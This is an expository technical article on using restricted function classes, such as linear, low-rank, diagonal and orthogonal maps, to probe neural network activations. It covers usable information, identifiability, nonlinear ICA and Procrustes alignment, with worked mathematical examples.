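# Restricted function classes as probes of neural network structure

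## Fitting a limited map to a network's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Nobody labels them, and a large language model produces thousands for every word. To study them, researchers often choose a family of simple functions, such as all linear ones, search it for the member that best predicts some target from the activations, and measure how well it predicts. The family is called a *function class*, and it is *restricted* when the researcher deliberately keeps it smaller than the available data and computing power would allow.

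The practice in its present form is about a decade old. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work on word vectors from 2015, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied it to image classifiers soon afterwards. Experiments described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) have since helped Google put small classifiers on the activations of its public Gemini models, where they flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

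A larger class of functions always fits the data at least as well as a smaller class inside it. The reason to use the smaller class is, roughly, that a good fit is weak evidence about a network if the class could have fitted anything.

### Layers and the residual stream

A network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. Each layer returns a new vector of the same length for every token, so a token's activation at each layer is a point in $d$-dimensional space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

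Most language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which computes a token's output partly from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector alone. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector they received:

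$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The bare $h_\ell$ on the right is the *skip connection*, which carries the old vector past the layer unchanged. The running vector is the *residual stream*, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added. (Statisticians use "residual" for what a fitted function leaves unexplained. "Remainder" avoids the clash.)

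Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions and subspaces instead.

Some recent models depart from this picture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of Chinese models that widen the stream from one vector per token to several, with learned matrices that mix them between layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) finds modest exchange between the streams in layers 0 to 21 of the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and almost none after that. Attention residuals are a bigger change. Each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, with weights that differ from token to token (*Dual Attention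 Residuals*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of this scheme. In such a model, subtracting one layer's input from the next layer's input no longer gives what the layer added, so findings about the step from layer to layer in older transformers may not carry over.

### The procedure

The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs and stores pairs $(h_i, y_i)$, where $h_i$ is an activation and $y_i$ is the target. Next comes the choice of a class $\mathcal F$. Fitting means finding the map in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest total error,

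$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T \in \mathcal F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - T(h_i) \rVert^2 ,$$

where a classification loss replaces the squared distance if the target is a category. The part of the target that the best map does not reproduce, $r_i = y_i - \hat T(h_i)$, is the remainder. None of this takes much equipment. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, sampled eight token positions from each of 2,500 texts and ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card.

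Error on the pairs used for fitting is a poor guide because it can only fall as $\mathcal F$ grows, so researchers report error on held-out data, meaning pairs not used in the fit. The choice of held-out data also matters. Kramár and colleagues tested only on kinds of data that differed from the training set, and found that classifiers fitted to short prompts did badly on long ones.

Many studies look only at how well $\hat T$ performs. Yoo also treats the remainder as a finding, a sign of structure outside the chosen class. The remainder depends on that class, though. If the researcher enlarges $\mathcal F$, the new map may capture some of the structure that was in the remainder, even though the network hasn't changed.

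### Linear maps, rank and the singular value decomposition

A linear map multiplies its input by a matrix, $T(h) = Ah$, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. An affine map, $T(h) = Ah + b$, also adds a fixed vector $b$, so a zero input can give a nonzero output. Most probes that the literature calls linear are affine.

Linear does not mean small. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with $d = 4{,}096$, a matrix from one layer's activation to the next has nearly 17 million entries. One way to shrink the class is to limit the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can vary:

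$$\operatorname{rank}(A) = \dim \{Ah : h \in \mathbb{R}^d\}.$$

A map of rank 64 between the same two layers needs about half a million numbers.

The singular value decomposition makes rank visible. It writes any square matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_i$. Each piece measures how far the input points along $v_i$, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and sends it out along $u_i$. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Keeping the $r$ largest pieces and dropping the rest gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $A$.

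Yoo obtains low-rank maps by fitting an unrestricted matrix and then truncating it. This gives the rank-$r$ matrix nearest to the fitted one, but it may not be the rank-$r$ map with the smallest error on the activations, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Some of the remainder may therefore come from the truncation, and a better map of the same rank would remove that part.

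### Three uses of a fitted map

The oldest use of a fitted map is as a *probe*, a small model trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a label for a chosen property. At each layer, Alain and Bengio fitted a probe of the form $\operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$, an affine map of the activations $h$ followed by a softmax, which converts the map's outputs to class probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with skip connections, probe error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

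A target can also be a number. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran place names through Llama-2-7B and fitted a linear map from the activation at the end of each name to the place's latitude and longitude. The usual score for such a fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat T(h_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target. A perfect map scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. On held-out places the probe scored 0.88, which might suggest that the model contains a map of the world. Barenholtz then held out whole continents in place of a random selection, and the score dropped below zero. Much of the original success came from sorting places into the right country. A predictor that is given the true country and guesses its average coordinates reaches 0.96.

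The same study shows why the two parts of a fit should be inspected separately, since a part's size is a poor guide to what it contains. Barenholtz fitted a second linear map, from static word vectors to the model's activations. A static word vector records which other words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every sentence. This map predicted a third or less of the variance in the activations. Yet when Barenholtz removed the predicted part and probed the remainder for coordinates, the score fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing an equal share of variance along random directions barely changed the score.

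A map can also be fitted to predict a token's activation one layer later. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one matrix per layer for all tokens and reported a score, in effect an $R^2$, of about 0.99. Much of that score comes from the skip connection. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the old activation, the identity map, $T(h) = h$, leaves an error about a tenth as long as the target, or about 1% of its squared length. They found that the layers' additions were short, and that the score dropped markedly when they subtracted the old activation and fitted only what the layer had added.

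Yoo fits *tokenwise* maps, which compute a token's next activation from its current activation alone, and measures them in two ways. Relative error compares the length of the remainder with the length of the target:

$$\text{RelErr} = \frac{\lVert \hat T(h_\ell) - h_{\ell+1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1} \rVert}.$$

A small relative error can still matter a great deal to the output, so Yoo also puts $\hat T(h_\ell)$ in place of the true activation, runs the remaining layers, and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before ($P$) and after ($Q$). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference:

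$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the model at first gave two tokens an even chance and now gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

To see whether larger errors go with larger changes in output, Yoo uses Spearman's rank correlation. It sorts the tokens by each quantity and compares their places in the two orders. Without ties,

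$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i g_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gap between token $i$'s two places. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. Because only the order counts, the relation need not be a straight line. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, the average was 0.88.

The most ambitious use is to match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result somewhere, and then adds $z$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites the supposed location of $x + y$ with its contents from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The *interchange intervention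 accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

In a real model the variable rarely sits in a neat set of coordinates, and a fitted map has to find it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along them:

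$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o).$$

Here $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from the other one. Replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should make the model answer December. With eight directions at the right layer, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. The search adjusts $R$ until the model's final answers agree with the algorithm's, so the error is measured only on the output and there is no target activation to match.

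### Too large and too small

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the limit from this last method, letting the search use any invertible function to re-express the activations before the swap. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though untrained models cannot do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence that names two people.

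Probes have the same weakness in a milder form. An affine map with $d$ inputs can reproduce any labels, even random ones, for up to $d$ examples if their activations are linearly independent. When $d$ is in the thousands, many commonly used datasets are small enough to fit this way. Testing on held-out data exposes this memorisation, because a probe fitted to random labels does no better than chance on new examples.

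They do not expose a probe that succeeds on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained classifier of handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews outside its training set better than chance. Random layers scramble their input but keep much of its information, which the probe can use to learn the task. Restricting the probe to a linear class does not prevent this. The remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results.

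A class can also be too small. Suppose that an activation contains two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that the label is their product. The affine map with the least squared error always predicts zero, so its $R^2$ is zero, while a small nonlinear network recovers the label exactly. Belinkov notes that researchers have often taken low accuracy to mean that a property is absent from the activations. That inference would be wrong here, because the two numbers determine the label.

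*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says the function class should be rich enough to fit well, but not so rich that many incompatible explanations fit equally well. Yoo wants a class that captures the main part of a layer's step and still leaves a meaningful remainder. Neither gives a rule for choosing such a class. Most researchers use linear maps and justify them with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features do not fit this hypothesis.

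## Why a limited class can tell you more

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, makes a limited class look like a mistake. It is the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit). The definition assumes a reader who can compute anything. For such a reader processing never helps, because $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for every function $t$. This is the data processing inequality. Each layer of a network is a function of the input text, so no layer can hold more Shannon information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself did. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a machine which replaced every sentence with its own serial number would match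 BERT by this measure. Mutual information therefore cannot show what a network's layers accomplish.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans because a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

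The paper's remedy is to limit the reader to a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules. Each rule $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the values of $Y$. It also supplies a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ for use when there is no observation. Uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any rule in the set can approach, with the observation and without it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

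These are the $\mathcal V$-entropies, and their difference is the *usable information*:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The set must also let the reader ignore the observation, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. An affine probe meets this condition because setting its weights to zero leaves a constant prediction.

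If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear maps that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the target's total variance, up to the choice of units. Reporting the $R^2$ of a linear probe therefore amounts to reporting usable information for this class.

The encrypted messages also show why processing can increase usable information. Let $t$ be decryption and $f$ a rule that reads plain text, so that decrypting and then reading is the combined rule $f(t(x))$. Decrypting in advance adds nothing if the class contains all functions, because it already contains this combined rule. Ordinary text classifiers don't include the rule, so decryption takes the information they can use from almost none to a great deal. Similarly, a network layer can increase the information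 that a linear probe can use.

### The product of two signs, in bits

We can calculate the difference exactly for the earlier example of a label that no affine map can predict. The label is $y = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are random signs (+1 or −1). Half of the labels are +1, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. Together, $a$ and $b$ determine $y$, so their Shannon information about $y$ is also 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and gives the true label the probability $1/(1+e^{-ys})$. Its loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-ys})$. This is a convex function of $ys$, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average value of $ys$. Since $a^2 = b^2 = 1$, that average is

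$$\mathbb E[ys] = w_1 \mathbb E[b] + w_2 \mathbb E[a] + c\,\mathbb E[ab] = 0.$$

No choice of weights can bring the average loss below $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, which the probe could reach by ignoring its input, so the usable information is 0 bits.

A degree-2 probe can also use the product $ab$, for example with the score $s = k\,ab$. Then $ys = k$ for every example, so the loss is about 0.01 bits at $k = 5$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows. The usable information is therefore 1 bit.

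Suppose the next layer multiplies $a$ by $b$ and stores the result in its own coordinate. The linear probe's score rises from 0 bits to 1, while the degree-2 probe scores 1 bit at both layers, so only the weaker probe shows where the network did the multiplication.

Usable information is also easier to estimate with a smaller class. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the estimate from a finite sample and the true value. The bound is looser for richer classes, and for typical classes it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

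It may seem odd that the amount of information in a network depends on the probe used to read it, so that a better probe increases it even if the network hasn't changed. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* suggests either accepting this dependence or treating each score as a lower bound on the information the network contains.

A more serious limit is that a network may never use what a probe can extract. *Use and usability* (Lange, Richmond and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network uses information from whether a representation carries it and whether the format makes it usable. Hewitt answers that people adapt trained networks to many other tasks, so what is easy to extract matters even if the original outputs don't depend on it. That is a fair defence of probing a general-purpose model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a particular output.

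### Information beyond a baseline

Much of what a probe extracts from a layer is already available in the network's input. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on static word vectors tags most of them correctly. Researchers often subtract this baseline's score from the layer's score, but the result can mislead. In Hewitt's example, a sentence uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. The word-vector probe has to give both the same tag, and it gets 75% of the words right. A hypothetical representation encodes the part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one, and a probe on it scores 25%. Subtracting the baseline gives −50 percentage points, even though the representation encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks.

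Hewitt and colleagues instead give one probe the baseline $B$ and another probe both $B$ and the representation $R$. The improvement estimates the conditional usable information,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R).$$

In the example, the improvement is 25 points. The conditional quantity can also be larger than the unconditional one. With the product label, $b$ alone provides no information about the label, even to an unrestricted probe, but it provides a full bit to a degree-2 probe that already has $a$.

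The choice of measure changed a finding about ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Earlier studies had found that part of speech was easier to read from the lower layer. Hewitt and colleagues got the same result with affine probes and subtraction, at 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditioning on the embeddings instead gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about part of speech appeared to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Under the conditional measure, only the part already present in the embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

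### What the remainder contains

The remainder, as noted earlier, depends on the class. Let $h$ be a token's activation, $h'$ its activation one layer later, and $T_{\mathcal F}$ the map in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest expected squared error. Then

$$h' = T_{\mathcal F}(h) + r_{\mathcal F}.$$

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that the choice of function class can change how similar two layers appear. The paper compares 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, using a similarity score derived from usable information that is in effect an $R^2$. For every pair, affine maps scored higher than rotations with a common scale factor, which scored higher than rotations alone.

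To see where this ends, let $\mathcal F$ grow until it contains every tokenwise map. Write $m(h) = \mathbb E[h' \mid h]$ for the average next activation among all cases that share the same $h$. For any map $T$,

$$\mathbb E\lVert h' - T(h)\rVert^2 = \mathbb E\lVert h' - m(h)\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\lVert m(h) - T(h)\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because $h' - m(h)$ averages to zero at every value of $h$. The choice of $T$ affects only the last term, so the best map is the one closest to $m$. As the class grows to include all tokenwise maps, $T_{\mathcal F}$ approaches $m$ and the remainder approaches

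$$r = h' - \mathbb E[h' \mid h],$$

which is the part of the next activation that the token's own state cannot predict. In a transformer with fixed weights, this part exists because the same $h$ can occur among different surrounding tokens, which influence $h'$ through attention.

For a smaller class the remainder has two parts:

$$r_{\mathcal F} = \big[h' - m(h)\big] + \big[m(h) - T_{\mathcal F}(h)\big].$$

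The remainder mixes influence from the context with any tokenwise computation the class cannot express, such as a nonlinear step in the MLP. Fitting on a finite sample adds estimation error, because it only approximates $T_{\mathcal F}$. The remainders Yoo measured in language models may contain all three.

A one-dimensional example shows that the split need not follow the network's own components. Let $h$ be a standard normal variable and

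$$h' = h + \tfrac12(h^2 - 1) + c,$$

where $c$ is what attention adds and has variance 1. If $c$ is independent of $h$, the best affine map is $T(h) = h$. The remainder has variance 1.5, and a third of this comes from the quadratic term, which has nothing to do with context. Now suppose that $c = 0.6h + 0.8e$, where $e$ is independent of $h$ and has variance 1. The best affine map becomes $T(h) = 1.6h$. It has absorbed 36% of the variance that attention contributed, while the quadratic term is still in the remainder. Allowing quadratic maps removes that term but does not bring back what the affine part absorbed.

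If $h$ encoded the whole preceding text, however scrambled, an unrestricted map could decode the text, compute what attention would add and predict $h'$ exactly. The remainder would then be zero no matter how much attention contributed. A linear map usually can't do this decoding, which is a reason to prefer its remainder even though it also includes nonlinear effects of $h$.

### When the data allow only one answer

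Sutter and colleagues' proof that unrestricted maps can match a network to any algorithm has an older counterpart in statistics. A statistical model is *identifiable* if different parameters always produce different distributions of data:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of flips can determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately.

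Factor analysis has the same problem. It assumes that the observed data are a linear mixture $x = As$ of hidden variables $s$, which are independent and Gaussian with unit variance. If $A$ is a rotation and there is no noise, the density of the data is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-n/2} e^{-\frac12 \lVert A^\top x\rVert^2} = (2\pi)^{-n/2} e^{-\frac12 \lVert x\rVert^2},$$

because rotations preserve length. $A$ has dropped out, and any rotated set of factors fits equally well.

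Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear mixture but requires that at most one hidden variable is Gaussian. This is enough to determine the hidden variables up to order and scale, including sign. To see why, suppose that two sets of independent components, $s$ and $x$, fit the same data. After both are standardised, $x = As$ for some rotation $A$. Because the components of $x$ are independent, the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p(x)$ is diagonal. That matrix equals $ADA^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries $(\log p_i)''(s_i)$. If all the components are Gaussian, $D$ is minus the identity, so $ADA^\top$ is diagonal for every rotation. If at most one is Gaussian, the entries of $D$ all differ at some value of $s$, and there $ADA^\top$ is diagonal only if $A$ just reorders the components or flips their signs. The scale is undetermined because doubling a component and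 halving its column of the mixing matrix leaves the data unchanged.

This uniqueness disappears if the mixture can be any smooth invertible function, $x = f(s)$. A construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows why. Take two observed variables and define

$$z = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

which is the rank of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Whatever $x_1$ is, $z$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, z)$ therefore qualifies as a set of independent components, and the same recipe works from $x_2$ or from any combination of the two. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) puts it, this leads to the "absurd case" in which any observed variable could count as an independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one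 limits the mixing functions.

Limiting them can restore uniqueness, but only with the right limit. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, compared several classes:

| Allowed mixing functions | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Linear | The hidden variables, up to order and scale |
| Conformal (preserve angles locally) | The hidden variables, up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale |
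| Orthogonal coordinate maps (the derivative's columns are perpendicular) | Uniqueness against smooth changes away from the edges of the domain; full uniqueness unproved |
| Volume-preserving | No unique solution, even if the hidden variables' distribution is known |
| Any smooth invertible function | No unique solution |

The results for linear and conformal maps need conditions on the hidden variables, chiefly that at most one is Gaussian in three or more dimensions. Volume-preserving maps don't give a unique answer because they satisfy only one equation on their derivatives at each point. In $d$ dimensions conformal maps satisfy $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ equations, or 54 when $d = 10$. These equations are so restrictive that, between spaces of the same dimension $d \geq 3$, the only conformal maps are shifted and scaled rotations or reflections, sometimes combined with an inversion. A class small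 enough to give a unique answer may therefore be too small to contain the true mixture. Richer data can also give a unique answer, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that use time series or an extra observed variable that changes the distribution of the hidden ones.

### What this permits for trained networks

The ICA theorems assume that independent hidden variables produced the data through a map in the chosen class. Researchers who fit maps to a language model's activations rarely have separate evidence that this assumption holds. Without such evidence, a uniqueness theorem guarantees at most that the method has one answer, which may be wrong. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Position* (2026) says that well-known studies left assumptions unstated, including that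 the dictionary recovers the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that the features sparse autoencoders find are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

Other theorems apply to language models more directly, because they start from the model's outputs. A language model gives the next token $y$ after text $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is an output vector for the token. The probabilities determine every product $f(x)^\top(g(y) - g(y_0))$, where $y_0$ is a reference token. With enough different tokens, these products give linear equations that can be solved for $f(x)$. Therefore, if two models of equal width give identical probabilities for every text, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear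 map, provided that the activations and output vectors vary in every direction.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) dropped the requirements of equal width and full variation. The linear relation then holds only between certain subspaces of the final activations. The paper also proved that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. This gives some support for using linear maps at the last layer, where a single coordinate may mean different things in two equivalent models.

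The support is weaker for models whose outputs only nearly agree, as is likely when they are trained separately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models with an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their outputs, but no linear map between their final activations. They did this by rearranging the output vectors, moving each activation so that its best-matching output vector stayed the same, and lengthening the output vectors. Nearly all the probability then goes to the best match, so the positions of the other vectors hardly affect the output. Similarly, some trained image classifiers performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar activations. In experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar activations.

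Most probing is done on earlier layers, which these theorems do not cover. Hyvärinen and colleagues list as an open question whether such guarantees for a network's last layer can extend to its intermediate layers, although proofs exist for some architectures. For the middle layers of a language model, the case for linear maps has to come mostly from experiments.

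## Diagonal, orthogonal, low-rank and shallow nonlinear maps

The class of linear maps is large, so a researcher who wants a more demanding test has to restrict it, usually to diagonal, orthogonal or low-rank maps. Diagonal maps rescale coordinates without mixing them. Orthogonal maps can mix coordinates but preserve lengths. Low-rank maps can both mix and stretch, but their output depends on only a few directions of the input. Shallow nonlinear maps are not restricted to being linear, although a class of small ones does not include every linear map.

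The formulas for linear classes below omit the constant offset $b$. For each class, subtracting the means from the activations and targets, fitting the map, and then adding the target mean back gives the same result as fitting $b$ directly.

### Diagonal maps

A diagonal map multiplies each coordinate by its own number:

$$T(h) = (a_1 h_1,\; a_2 h_2,\; \dots,\; a_d h_d).$$

The coordinates do not interact, so fitting the map takes $d$ separate regressions with one unknown each,

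$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i h_{ij}\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i h_{ij}^2},$$

where $h_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of example $i$. Some researchers also require $a_j \ge 0$, as Yoo does. The best fit then replaces every negative $a_j$ with zero and keeps the rest. A map of this kind can stretch a coordinate, shrink it or switch it off, but it cannot flip the sign, and its output never points more than 90 degrees away from its input.

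A diagonal map scales each coordinate separately, so using one assumes that each input coordinate stands for the same thing as the target coordinate with the same index. This assumption is reasonable between two layers of one transformer, because the skip connection copies each coordinate to itself. It has no such justification between two separately trained models, where a diagonal map would fail even if the models had identical neurons in a different order. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes one-to-one matching of neurons, even with reordering allowed, as the most stringent notion of similarity between networks.

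A good diagonal fit suggests that the two sets of coordinates match one to one, but a bad fit is harder to interpret. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses a closely related test, which correlates each coordinate of one model with the same coordinate of another. The paper notes that correlations can be low even when the two models encode similar information, because information held in one coordinate of one model may be spread across several coordinates of the other.

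In the right coordinates, a diagonal map can do as well as or better than less restricted maps. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary of features for several language models, so each feature has the same index in every model. Predicting one model's feature values from another's by rescaling each feature separately gave an $R^2$ between 0.69 and 0.74 across six pairs of models. Maps that could combine features reached 0.66 to 0.70 and did not score higher on any pair.

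### Orthogonal maps

An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection:

$$T(h) = Qh, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

It preserves lengths, distances and angles. Finding the best $Q$ is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to fit his bed (an odd name for a method that forbids stretching). Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, and it needs only one singular value decomposition. Because $Q$ preserves length, the total error is

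$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - Qh_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i y_i^\top Q h_i ,$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. Let $M = \sum_i y_i h_i^\top$, with singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then

$$\sum_i y_i^\top Q h_i = \operatorname{tr}(M^\top Q) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\, U^\top Q V) = \sum_j \sigma_j Z_{jj}, \qquad Z = U^\top Q V .$$

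$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives

$$\hat Q = UV^\top .$$

Many researchers also allow a common scale factor, $T(h) = cQh$. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, reviews this extension. The best $Q$ does not change, and the best scale is $\hat c = \sum_j \sigma_j / \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2$. The error relative to the size of the target is then

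$$1 - \frac{\big(\sum_j \sigma_j\big)^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 \,\sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2}.$$

This expression is symmetric in $h$ and $y$, so mapping layer A to layer B gives the same relative error as mapping B to A. Unrestricted linear regression lacks this symmetry. One can also fit a separate scale for each output coordinate after the rotation, but this problem has no closed-form solution, and the usual algorithm alternates between fitting the rotation and the scales.

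The orthogonal class assumes that two sets of activations have the same shape and differ only in orientation. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) calls this a "principled middle ground" because it ignores rotations but preserves the distances between inputs. In practice, the method needs spaces of equal dimension and some way of pairing the examples, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out.

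If a rotation maps one set of activations onto another, rotating the weights of a linear probe for the first set gives an equally accurate probe for the second. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) extends this to imperfect fits by proving that the error left by the best rotation, after suitable normalisation, limits how much linear readouts of the two representations can differ on average.

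Rotations sometimes do as well as much less constrained maps. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 17 language models using vectors that represent words, derived from each model's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of later activations with respect to earlier ones). It maps these vectors from one model to another by rotation or by ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights. In late layers, rotation did at least as well in 49 of 56 pairings. Halfway through the models, rotation ranked the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for ridge regression. The linear class includes every rotation, so it is at least as expressive. Ridge regression does worse on new words because its millions of free parameters leave more room for error in the fit, or because the penalty shrinks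 the weights too much.

An orthogonal map can also show that information has moved rather than disappeared. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers to solve logic problems. They added a learned vector to each token's starting vector to mark its role, such as "rule" or "conclusion". The activations became less similar to these role vectors in deeper layers, but much of the similarity returned when they used a Procrustes map to carry each layer's activations back to the input space.

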